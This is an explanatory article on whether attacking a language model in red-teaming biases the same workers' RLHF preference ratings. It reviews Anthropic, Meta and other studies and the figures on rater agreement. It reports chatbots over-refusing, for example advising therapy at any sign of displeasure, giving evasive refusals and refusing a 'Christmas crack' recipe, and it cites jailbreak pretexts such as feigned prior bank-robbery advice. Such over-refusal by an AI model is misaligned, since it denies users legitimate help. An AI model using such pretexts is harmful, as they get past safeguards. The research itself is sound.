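# Does attacking an AI model bias the same person's preference ratings?

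## What do attackers and preference raters do, and when are they the same person?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce more responses like the ones people chose. The method is useful because most people cannot define a good answer but can choose between two.

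Developers also pay people to attack their models. In red-teaming, a person talks to a model and tries to make it produce harmful or rule-breaking output, so that the developer can find the weaknesses and train them away. Attacking and rating are both often done by contractors or by crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks online, and sometimes one person does both. This raises the question of whether trying to make a model misbehave changes how that person later judges responses. If it does, the change could pass into the model, which learns from those judgments.

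### How a choice between two responses trains a model

A preference rater compares an AI model's responses. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe how raters did this for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. The rater read an unfinished dialogue with several possible continuations and chose the best, and the dialogue continued from there. When a rater chooses between two responses, the result is a preference pair, which consists of the conversation so far, the chosen response and the rejected one.

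In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic also let workers mark how strongly they preferred a response. They dropped comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

The developer then trains a second model, the preference model, on many thousands of pairs. It takes in a conversation and a response and outputs a single score. Training raises the scores of responses that raters picked and lowers the scores of those they didn't, until the difference between two scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one response to the other.

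From then on, the preference model replaces the raters. The chatbot responds to a prompt, the preference model scores the response, and a learning algorithm uses that score as a reward, adjusting the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting far from its starting point. Bai and colleagues ran this stage on 137,000 prompts from their collected conversations and 369,000 written by a language model. For the model-written prompts, nearly three quarters of the total, the preference model had to extrapolate from what raters had preferred on other prompts.

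Raters often disagree with each other, and they are not much more consistent with their own earlier choices. Glaese and colleagues found that their raters agreed on the best of three responses 67% of the time, excluding ties. In a study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden, and they favoured the same response in 68% of them. That study involved no attacks, so a rater who changes her mind after a session of attacks may only be showing ordinary inconsistency. Random changes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias does not.

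### What an attacker leaves behind

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the attacker's side in detail. In the study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Before each attack, the worker typed a short description of the plan. The worker then talked with the model, usually for one to four turns, and at every turn chose the more harmful of two responses. Afterward, the worker rated the success of their own attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful").

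Ganguli and colleagues used every attacker as a kind of rater. The attackers' choices at each turn had the same form as ordinary preference pairs, except that attackers picked the worse response. Ganguli and colleagues trained a preference model on these choices to give the higher score to the response the attacker had not chosen.

Each of Sparrow's attackers saw one rule, such as a ban on offering financial advice, and tried to get the model to break it in conversation. The same person then marked whether it had. These judgments trained a separate scoring model, and Sparrow's reward combined its scores with the preference model's. So an attacker's judgment can affect the finished chatbot even where attackers never compare two responses.

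### Four degrees of combining the jobs

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers and the rest were automated. Some had only one role, writing prompts, while others had separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. The important factor in tracing a bias is how close the attack is to the rating.

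The two roles overlap most when one person rates the same conversation they are attacking. Attackers then have a stake in the outcome, because the response they pick decides where the attack goes next and they grade their own work in the self-rating. Interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, suggest that red-teamers often have to label disturbing outputs as well.

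In a looser arrangement, the same person attacks in some conversations and rates in others. The rater gains nothing from either response, so only what the person carries over mentally from attacking could affect the ratings. Bai and colleagues allowed for this when they frequently invited attackers to switch to ordinary helpfulness work. This arrangement is also the cleanest test of the question, because any difference in later ratings would have to come from the person rather than the task.

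A developer can also keep one pool of workers but forbid them to rate their own conversations. Ganguli and colleagues did something close to this in a follow-up. They had each of 1,000 attacks re-rated for success by three reviewers who had not written it. The reviewers came from Upwork, a freelancing site that had also supplied 17 of the 324 attackers. This rule removes raters' stake in their own attacks, but it doesn't address habits they may have picked up while attacking.

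Only separate pools remove both. They are hard to confirm, because the same people may work on several stages of a pipeline. *SURE* (2026), for instance, has a separate stage in which crowdworkers screen responses to adversarial prompts for correctness and then score them for safety, but whether those workers also do other stages depends on who is hired for each. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that public sources typically do not report how far safety labellers and preference raters overlap, or which tasks a given worker did before.

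### A morning of attacks and an afternoon of ratings

Suppose a worker named Marta has both jobs. In the morning she attacks a chatbot, posing as a novelist who needs a realistic poisoning, then as a worried parent, then as a chemistry teacher. Most attempts end in a refusal, but a few succeed. In the afternoon she reads strangers' ordinary conversations about cover letters, sore knees and broken boilers, and picks the better response in each. Her morning's work could affect these ratings in several ways.

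One is her mood. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, had 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities spend up to 45 minutes drawing out stereotypes about people like themselves. Distress and negative mood both rose by about one standard deviation, a large effect, while positive mood stayed level. The study had no control group and no rating task afterwards, so at most it shows that attacking worsens mood, and it doesn't test whether that mood affects later ratings. The topic was also a sensitive one for these participants. The attackers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues chose their own topics, said they enjoyed the work and reported no significant negative emotions, so Marta may well be in a good mood when she comes back from lunch.

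Attacking the model may also change what Marta compares answers against. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next text tended to get a lower subjectivity score than it otherwise might have. That is one person's observation, but larger samples also show order effects. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. If judgments of harm shift the way the Estonian annotator described for subjectivity, a merely rude answer will look mild to Marta after a morning of vile text.

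Her beliefs could have the opposite effect. She has watched the model fail and has spent three hours inventing innocent reasons for bad requests. When a stranger writes that a question is for a novel, she may doubt it because she has used that excuse herself.

Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment comparing the ordinary preference ratings of people who had just attacked a language model with those of people who had not. In the closest experiment, from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a simulated self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law, another group a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third group no video. Everyone then chose between pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had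 seen the good drive (p = 0.015, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap).

The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. Each group had 46 members after exclusions, and the analysis kept only answers given with extreme confidence. No participant attacked anything, but the result is modest evidence that watching a system fail can affect later choices about its behaviour, which is one step in Marta's case.

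Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a related possibility, the "workforce carryover pathway", in which strain from labelling harmful content might follow workers into preference rating. They say public evidence does not show this happening. They guess that strained raters would favour warm, validating responses, though one could also predict a preference for refusals. They expect models trained on such ratings to lean towards supportive engagement instead of formulaic refusals.

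### Three ways in which judgment could shift

Two of the possible shifts concern the harm threshold, the degree of apparent harm at which a person starts to call a response harmful. Suspicion is a lowered threshold, so the person calls a larger number of harmless responses harmful. Suppose a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous together. One response names bleach and ammonia and explains that the fumes damage the lungs, and the other advises reading the labels. Marta would normally pick the first because it is more useful. If the morning has made her suspicious, she reads the first as a recipe for toxic gas and picks the second.

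A lenient rater has a higher threshold for judging a response harmful, so more harmful responses pass. Suppose a user wants a message to a flatmate who owes rent, and the model offers two drafts. One is a firm reminder, and the other threatens to tell the flatmate's employer about his drinking. Most raters would reject the threat. Marta, who has seen a hundred worse things that morning, may find it merely blunt and choose it because it would probably get the money.

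A rater can come to prefer refusals without changing her threshold for calling a response harmful. Suppose someone has lost the key to her own garden shed and asks how to open the padlock. One response explains how, and the other politely declines and suggests a locksmith. Marta would call the explanation harmless if asked, but she picks the refusal because all morning a refusal meant that the model was doing its job. A taste for refusals changes only her choice, whereas suspicion would also change how she labels the explanation.

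If raters were suspicious or preferred refusals, training a model on their ratings would encourage over-refusal, where the model refuses requests it could safely answer. Leniency would have the opposite effect. If attacking made some workers suspicious and others lenient, the average rating might hardly change while raters agreed less with each other, so comparing only averages could miss the effect.

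According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording received harm ratings as much as 100 points apart. If wording can change ratings that much, a morning spent attacking a model might also shift a rater's threshold for harm, though the same instability would make a modest shift hard to detect.

### A change of judgment or a change in the data

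All three shifts are judgment effects, meaning that the same person, given the same two responses and the same instruction, would choose differently after attacking. A data-collection effect changes the recorded choices without changing the person's judgment, but the two kinds of effect can look identical in the data.

One reason attackers choose abusive responses is that they are instructed to choose the worse response. Such choices reveal nothing about the attackers' own taste, but they do limit what a model can learn. Bai and colleagues attribute some of the excessive caution in their early models to this design, not to any distortion in how workers judged.

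The mix of prompts can also make attackers' choices differ from ordinary raters'. Suppose Marta consistently prefers a refusal in 80% of pairs where the request is harmful and in 5% of the rest. If half of her morning requests are harmful, she will favour refusals in about 43% of her morning pairs. If only 2% of her afternoon requests are harmful, she will favour them in about 7% of her afternoon pairs. Anyone who compared attackers' choices with ordinary raters' without matching the prompts would wrongly conclude that attackers have a much stronger preference for refusals.

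Feffer and colleagues show how much the way attacks are collected can change their success rate. They kept the attacker (a language model), the attack method and the judge (also a program) fixed and varied only the instructions, using 45 versions to produce 22,500 attacks. Success rates were higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they defined harm explicitly. Because the judge stayed the same, these differences had to come from the conversations that the instructions produced. The way to rule out this explanation with human workers is to have people who have attacked and people who have not rate the same pairs of responses under the same instruction.

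## What happened when the same workers attacked a model and chose between its responses?

Anthropic and Meta each trained a chatbot on the choices of people who were trying to make it misbehave. Neither company tested whether attacking the chatbot changed how those people judged its responses, so the two projects can't settle the question. The meaning of a choice also depended on the instructions, since Anthropic asked its attackers to pick the worse of two responses and Meta asked for the safest. Both chatbots ended up too ready to refuse.

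### Anthropic's attackers chose the worse response

Bai and colleagues gave their workers two tasks in almost identical chat windows. In the helpfulness task, the workers asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the red-teaming task, headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", they tried to draw out harmful responses and picked the more harmful one at each turn of the conversation. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

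Anthropic inverted the attackers' choices before training the preference model, so the response that an attacker had passed over counted as the better one.

The first batch of data contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, all between responses from a model that had not yet gone through RLHF. Later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. Nearly all the red-teaming data used to train the chatbot therefore came from attacks on one early model.

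Early on, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic later relied on a select group of around 30. In one message to this group, Anthropic gave tips for both helpfulness and red-teaming. For helpfulness, it suggested asking the model to rewrite a text in another style. For red-teaming, it suggested pretending that the model had given useful advice the day before on how to rob a bank. So Anthropic expected these core workers to do both tasks. A second, larger group mostly did red-teaming.

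Anthropic invited attackers to switch to the helpfulness task to spare them upsetting content, but this would make it harder to find an effect of attacking in the data. The people who switched may have been those most upset by the content, so a difference between their ratings and other people's could come from temperament rather than from attacking.

Anthropic's researchers also labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers on about 63%; chance agreement would be 50%. They called this poor compared with similar projects, though they suspected that the sample was unusually hard. The sample covered both tasks, so the figure cannot show whether the workers chose less reliably while attacking.

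Separate figures for the two tasks might not have helped much. When Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations, the workers who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement, apparently because the choices were harder. Attackers raise difficult subjects as part of their task, so lower agreement with their choices might not indicate bias.

### The chatbot that recommended therapy

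Earlier in the project, many of the trained chatbots gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. They advised users to seek therapy or professional help at any sign of displeasure, which made them much less useful.

Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They compared the chatbot's scores during training with the range of scores for the responses that workers had originally chosen between. The chatbot had reached the top end of that range on red-teaming prompts but was still well within it on helpfulness prompts.

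They think harmlessness was easier to learn. To score well on an attack, a chatbot only has to recognise a harmful request and reply with something like "I can't answer that". Once it can do this, it has little more to learn from the red-teaming data. Helpfulness takes far more skill, so it improved more slowly.

Instead, they wanted a chatbot that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They could not train one on their data, because attackers always continued from the worse response and each conversation got worse. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons, so roughly three in four comparisons came after the chatbot had given the worse of two responses. The preference model learned which continuation was less bad, but its training data rarely included a good one.

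Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Bai and colleagues recommended that workers in future projects choose the best response, even during attacks.

Two other results count against a large effect of attacking on the workers' caution, although the therapy advice could suggest one. First, Anthropic trained some chatbots on the helpfulness comparisons alone, and these were far easier to attack than the ones also trained on red-teaming data. If attacking had given the regular workers a strong preference for refusals, the helpfulness-only chatbots should have learned it.

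Second, Anthropic trained preference models on different mixtures of helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. A model trained only on red-teaming comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the helpfulness choices, meaning it tended to score the responses that workers had rejected as less helpful higher than the ones they had chosen. Many of the same people made both sets of choices, so they evidently applied a different standard in each task.

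A small effect could still have escaped notice. Anthropic had no separate set of helpfulness ratings from people who had never attacked a model. Most helpfulness requests were also harmless, so a worker who had come to prefer refusals would have had few to choose. Anthropic did encourage workers to ask for help with tasks that seemed bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of swearing to make it friendly, and those conversations would be the best place to look for a change.

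### How a careful answer could lose to a refusal

The inverted labels could have favoured refusals without any change in the workers' judgment. Suppose Marta is attacking the chatbot and writes that she wants to read her boyfriend's messages without his knowledge. One response is "I can't help with that." The other warns that this is probably illegal and would destroy his trust, adds that abusive partners often use spying apps, and offers to help her plan a conversation about what is worrying her.

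Marta's task is to pick the more harmful response, and she picks the second, which she would also pick if asked for the better one. It isn't very harmful, but it mentions spying apps, so she can ask about those next, while the refusal would give her nothing to follow up on.

Anthropic then inverts her choice, so the preference model learns to score the flat refusal above the careful answer, although Marta thinks the careful answer is better. If she had been told to pick the better response, the same opinion would have trained the preference model to score the careful answer higher.

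This explanation is an inference from the instructions, because Bai and colleagues do not report why workers chose as they did. It also may not apply to every comparison. Marta might mark her preference as very slight, and Anthropic would then drop the comparison. If she were posing as someone in distress, she might find the curt refusal more harmful, and the inversion would then reward the careful answer. Still, an attacker will more often find an opening in a response that engages with the request, so the inverted labels probably favoured refusals overall.

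### Asking an attacker for the least harmful response

The obvious remedy is to let people attack the model but have them choose the less harmful response. Anthropic tried this in early versions of its experiment. Bai and colleagues say in a footnote that these two opposing tasks occasionally confused workers, and that this often led to errors in the data. They give no error rate.

Marta spends several minutes trying to get a harmful response, and when one appears she has to reject it and continue from the harmless one. If she picks the harmful response out of habit, her choice trains the preference model to score it higher. Errors like this would make a chatbot more permissive, whereas the inverted labels probably made it more cautious.

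The footnote is the closest the project comes to direct evidence that attacking a model interferes with choosing between its responses. But it concerns people pursuing two conflicting goals in the same conversation, who may have had no trouble choosing once the attack was over. Clearer instructions, the remedy Bai and colleagues proposed, might also have prevented the errors.

### Did the workers reward evasion?

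Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a follow-up from Anthropic, put more of the responsibility on the workers. They report that the earlier chatbot often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation. They say this was ultimately because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

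They also describe the original instruction differently, saying that Anthropic had asked workers to choose the more harmless response and that this probably produced a lot of data favouring evasion. They add in a footnote that asking for the more harmful response may also have contributed. Both accounts could be correct if Anthropic changed the instruction partway through, as the remark about early versions suggests, but this is a guess.

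The discrepancy matters because if the workers chose the more harmful response, they never had to favour a refusal. If they chose the more harmless one, they did pick refusals over other answers, but they may only have been following the instruction. A flat refusal is about as harmless as a response can be, and the instruction didn't mention usefulness.

Anthropic changed this instruction when it compared its chatbots for the new paper. When two responses were equally harmless, workers now had to prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained the problem. In the earlier paper, the chatbot trained on both kinds of data scored much higher on harmlessness than the one trained on helpfulness alone, but the gap was much smaller under the new instruction.

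Bai and colleagues suspect that the instruction caused the difference, and they are probably right, since it penalised the kind of response that the first chatbot relied on. But Anthropic had also switched from workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork to workers from the data company Surge AI, and this may explain some of the difference.

### Anthropic replaces the attackers' choices

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic mainly tried to train a harmless chatbot without human judgments of harm. It used 42,496 attack prompts written by people and another 140,335 written by a language model. A chatbot produced two responses to each prompt, and another model compared them using one of 16 written principles. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities that the comparing model assigned to the two responses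 became the training label.

This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. Attackers still influenced the chatbot through the prompts they had written, but the responses they had chosen no longer mattered. Anthropic kept human judgments for the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. If attacking had changed how workers rated ordinary responses, that change would still have been in the helpfulness data.

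Bai and colleagues reported that the new chatbot was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections to a harmful request. With too much training, however, some versions became overly harsh, and others added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses to attacks.

That is similar to recommending therapy to everyone, but this time no attacker had chosen between the responses to harmful prompts. So a chatbot can develop exaggerated responses of this kind when developers optimize too hard for a score, even if the harmlessness labels come from a machine. The therapy advice in the first project is therefore weak evidence about the attackers' state of mind.

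### Meta's attackers chose the safest response

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot Llama 2-Chat, describes giving the same annotators both jobs, a combination that had confused some of Anthropic's workers. The annotators wrote a prompt that they thought would draw out unsafe behaviour, then compared the chatbot's responses and chose the safest.

Meta gave its annotators more guidance than Anthropic had given its workers. A good response was supposed to address any immediate danger, explain the risks and then offer further information if possible. Annotators also had to pass qualifying tests, one of which required them to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. This may have spared them some of the confusion and should have discouraged them from choosing bare refusals.

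Meta sorted the resulting comparisons by whether each response was safe. In 18% of them, the annotator chose a safe response over an unsafe one. Both responses were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta left out every case where the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response.

A lenient or confused attacker would have been easiest to spot in those missing cases. The filter kept such choices from affecting the chatbot, but it also removed them from the published breakdown. It did not correct for a preference for refusals, because when both responses were safe, an annotator could pick the refusal over a more useful answer every time and the comparisons would stay in the data.

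Meta trained six versions of the chatbot to measure how safety data affected it. All six used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, but the amount of safety data ranged from none to about 100,000 samples. Meta then counted over-refusals, which it calls false refusals.

False refusals became more common as the safety data grew. On ordinary prompts they stayed very rare, between 0.006% (one case) and 0.05% (eight cases). On 210 prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, the rate rose from 15% to 27%, or about 25 more refusals. One asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and Llama 2-Chat refused, saying that crack is a dangerous and illegal drug. Meta concedes that its safety tuning sometimes "goes too far".

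Meta's researchers also show how the six versions responded to someone who wanted "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. With 10% of the safety data, the chatbot wrote a joke and added a reminder to keep things good-natured. With 25%, it objected but then offered milder jokes. With 50%, it refused to write any. Meta's safety preference model scored these responses at 0.18, 0.91 and 0.94.

The complete refusal scored slightly higher for safety than the compromise, even though Meta's guidelines favoured responses that give the user something. A separate preference model for helpfulness ranked the three responses in the opposite order, at 0.66, 0.48 and 0.41. This is only one example, but it shows how a chatbot could raise its safety score slightly by dropping the useful part of an answer.

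*From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) describes similar behaviour in a smaller study. Its annotators found that Llama 2-Chat sometimes refused because it detected a violent meaning in a prompt about something simple, like boarding a plane. Llama 1 never refused an instruction. This suggests that the refusals began with the later chat and safety training, but it doesn't show which part was responsible.

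Since Meta's attackers chose the safest response, inverted labels cannot be the whole explanation for over-refusal. But Llama 2-Chat is not a clean test of training without inverted labels, because Meta trained its safety preference model on all of Anthropic's roughly 44,000 red-teaming comparisons as well as its own. Some of Anthropic's inverted labels therefore influenced Meta's chatbot too.

Meta also did not vary who chose between the responses. Its six versions differed only in how much safety data they contained, and every version with safety data used work by people who had written attacks. Annotators who had never attacked a chatbot might have produced the same increase in false refusals.

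### What developers do now

By 2025, leading developers no longer treated a refusal as the ideal response to a risky request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The method penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, whether they help directly or steer the user towards something safer. Under this method, the careful answer about the boyfriend's messages should score higher than the flat refusal.

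GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes. It was also substantially more helpful, and its remaining unsafe responses were less severe.

Anthropic has also worked to reduce refusals by finding harmless ways to comply, according to its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews earlier training methods from academic researchers that encourage explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

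Anthropic also now relies more on written principles to judge responses. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. An attacker's choice between two responses probably affects training less than it did in 2022.

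People still do both kinds of work. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that the training data for its Claude 4 models included material from data-labelling services and paid contractors. In a passage from the later Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic says it hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It does not say there whether the same person may do more than one of these jobs.

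## Do attackers judge the success of their own attacks as others do?

In Anthropic's red-teaming study, attackers agreed with other people about the success of their attacks slightly less often than those people agreed with each other. The published figures do not show whether the attackers exaggerated their success or played it down. In three other projects, checkers rejected between 14% and 49% of the successes that attackers claimed. Those rates suggest exaggeration, but honest mistakes could produce similar ones.

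### How far Anthropic's reviewers agreed with its attackers

Ganguli and colleagues collected attackers' ratings of their own attacks on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings peaked at 0 and 4, and the attackers counted about 35% of their attacks as successes.

Ganguli and colleagues suspected that these ratings depended partly on who gave them. They randomly selected 1,000 attacks, half against a model whose only safeguard was a prompt with examples of good behaviour and half against a model trained with RLHF. Three reviewers then rated each conversation on the attackers' scale, answering a nearly identical question.

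To measure agreement, they used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck. It starts from the share of rater pairs who gave the same verdict on the same attack:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters can often agree by chance. If two raters each call 35% of attacks successful, they would agree on 54.5% of attacks even if they rated at random (12.25% where both say yes, plus 42.25% where both say no). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ganguli and colleagues give the lower limit as minus infinity, but with four raters it is −1/3.

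Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as successes and lower ratings as failures. Without the attacker, the reviewers' kappa on this yes-or-no version was 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues call all of these values "poor to fair agreement".

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often attackers and reviewers agreed. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If agreement averaged 0.55 across the three pairs of reviewers and 0.49 across all six pairs, it averaged about 0.43 across the pairs with an attacker. Assuming raters called about 35% of these attacks successful, two reviewers would agree on roughly 80% of attacks, and an attacker and a reviewer on roughly 74%.

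Most of the disagreement would exist even without the attacker. Two reviewers who took no part in the conversations would still disagree on one attack in five about whether it succeeded, and including the attacker adds about six disagreements per 100 attacks.

Even those six may have little to do with attacking. The reviewers shared a Slack channel where they could ask the researchers questions and show each other examples, which may have brought their standards closer together. Most attackers came from a different site, Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid them for each set of five conversations. Some hurried, reusing templates such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". Workers who hurry may also rate carelessly, which would lower agreement without favouring either verdict.

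### Why agreement does not reveal direction

An attacker overclaims when they count a success that a reviewer would reject, and underclaims when they miss one that a reviewer would count. Attackers would be likely to overclaim if attacking made them suspicious, because they would see harm where others see none, and to underclaim if it made them lenient.

Kappa can't distinguish between the two. For example, two groups of 100 attacks could each have one attacker's verdict and one reviewer's verdict per attack, with the verdicts differing on 20 attacks in each group.

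| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Both call it a success | 25 | 25 |
| Only the attacker does (overclaim) | 20 | 10 |
| Only the reviewer does (underclaim) | 0 | 10 |
| Both call it a failure | 55 | 55 |
| Success rate according to attackers | 45% | 35% |
| Success rate according to reviewers | 25% | 35% |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The attackers in the first group have a strong bias and report nearly twice as many successes as the reviewers do. Those in the second group have no overall bias. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is the same for both groups.

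The datasheet for the attacks Anthropic released lists every attacker's self-rating and, for the 1,000 reviewed attacks, the topic labels that reviewers added. It does not list the reviewers' success ratings, so outsiders cannot tell whether attackers rated their success higher or lower than reviewers did. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the average attacker rating and the average reviewer rating for those 1,000 attacks.

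The release includes a preference model's harmlessness score for each response, which offers a partial check on the attackers' ratings. Conversations that attackers rated as more successful tended to get worse scores, though with a lot of scatter. But the model was trained on attackers' choices between responses (after Anthropic inverted them), so it may share any bias the attackers had.

The two measures differed on one question, whether larger RLHF chatbots were harder to attack. The preference model's scores indicated that they were, while the attackers' self-ratings showed no clear trend with size. Attackers may have rated themselves more generously when a chatbot was hard to attack, counting a small slip by a cautious chatbot as a success. Or the scores may have exaggerated the improvement, since Anthropic had trained those chatbots to score well with the same preference model.

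### What happened when other people checked the claims

Two projects at Facebook AI Research directly counted how often attackers claimed a success that checkers rejected. The attackers were workers trying to trick a model into giving a wrong answer rather than a harmful one, so checkers could judge their claims more objectively.

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave each writer a short passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and asked for a statement that fitted the label. The writer succeeded if the model picked a different label. Two other people then checked whether the statement fitted, and a third settled any disagreement. The model's label differed from the writer's on 18.54% of statements, but the checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors, or 9.52% of all statements.

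In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had workers look for questions about a photograph that a model would answer wrongly. The workers themselves reported when the model was wrong. They claimed 33,074 errors in 75,669 questions (43.71%), and other people confirmed 28,522 (37.69% of all questions). About 14% of the claims were not confirmed, some because the question was unsuitable, such as "What is the capital of USA?", which can be answered without the photograph.

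Neither team had people check the cases in which a worker had not fooled the model. The checks could therefore show when workers overstated their success but not when they understated it, so even unbiased workers would have appeared to exaggerate.

Suppose that workers misjudge one case in ten, whether the model was right or wrong, and that the model gets 100 out of 1,000 cases wrong. The workers spot 90 of the 100 real errors and also mistake 90 of the 900 correct answers for errors. They claim 180 errors, and the checkers confirm 90. The claimed rate is therefore 18% and the confirmed rate is 9%, almost exactly what Nie and colleagues found.

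The same assumption fits the photograph project, even though far fewer claims failed there. The last column of the table adds the confirmed errors to the false claims that a one-in-ten mistake rate would produce.

| | Claimed errors | Confirmed errors | Share of claims confirmed | Claims expected from honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, round 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% | 26.3% |
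| Round 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% | 17.2% |
| Round 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% | 17.6% |
| All rounds | 18.54% | 9.52% | 51% | 18.5% |
| Sheng and colleagues | 43.71% | 37.69% | 86% | 43.5% |

This does not prove that the workers were unbiased, because the one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and in the first round workers claimed more errors than that rate would produce. But the rate is plausible. Nie and colleagues cite two similar datasets in which nobody was trying to fool a model, and checkers still disagreed with the writer's label about 15% of the time.

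Many of these disagreements have no clear right answer. One passage described a man who gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. A worker wrote that he gave "some" of it and labelled this statement definitely incorrect, but the model classified it as true. The checkers agreed with the worker. A logician would call the statement true, since anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it.

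The share of claims that are confirmed also depends on the difficulty of the task. When a model improves, it makes fewer real errors, but workers go on misjudging its correct answers, so a larger share of their claims fails even if they judge exactly as before. This probably explains why the share of confirmed claims fell from 62% to 49% after Nie and colleagues brought in a stronger model for the second round. Similarly, as chatbots become harder to attack, a larger share of claimed successes should be false, and a developer could easily mistake this for attackers exaggerating more.

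The effect of pay is less clear. Both projects paid a bonus only for errors that other people had confirmed, so a false claim earned nothing extra. But workers could stop at their first success and otherwise might have to make as many as ten attempts, so someone on a ninth attempt had a reason to be generous about what counted as an error. Neither team compared different ways of paying workers. Anthropic's attackers earned the same whether or not they succeeded, so they had no financial reason to inflate their self-ratings, though pride may still have led them to do so.

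### Checking claims of harm

People are more likely to disagree about whether an output is harmful than about whether an answer is wrong. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public competition to find innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. One participant found that "rock cleavage" produced nudity. Five professionals trained in safety rating judged each of the 1,518 submissions.

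In 29.4% of cases, at least three of the five raters called the picture safe, although the participant had submitted it as harmful. One very active participant supplied more than a third of the submissions, so this figure depends heavily on that person's standards.

The disagreement varied greatly with the type of harm. Participants marked 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and at least three professionals did the same for 769. Participants marked 407 as showing stereotypes or bias, but at least three professionals did so for only 3. These are totals, so the two groups may not have marked the same pictures, but the gap for stereotypes or bias is too large for that to matter much.

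Quaye and colleagues suggest that what people recognise as a stereotype depends on their background, and say that the professionals were probably much less diverse than the participants. In some of these cases, then, the attackers may have seen a real harm that the professionals missed, so a failed claim doesn't show which of them was right.

The professionals also judged the prompts. Participants were supposed to submit prompts that looked safe, but 47.6% of them failed to get three "safe" votes. Their submissions suggest that participants saw more harm in the pictures than the professionals did, and less in the prompts.

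This pattern matches the scoring. A submission earned 0.2 points for each professional who called the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, and the rules set no penalty for a failed one, so participants had an incentive to submit doubtful cases. Here too, the professionals saw only what participants had chosen to submit, so mistakes in the participants' favour were the most likely to show up. A change in the harm threshold wouldn't produce this pattern, because a more suspicious or more lenient person should shift their judgments of the prompt and the picture in the same direction.

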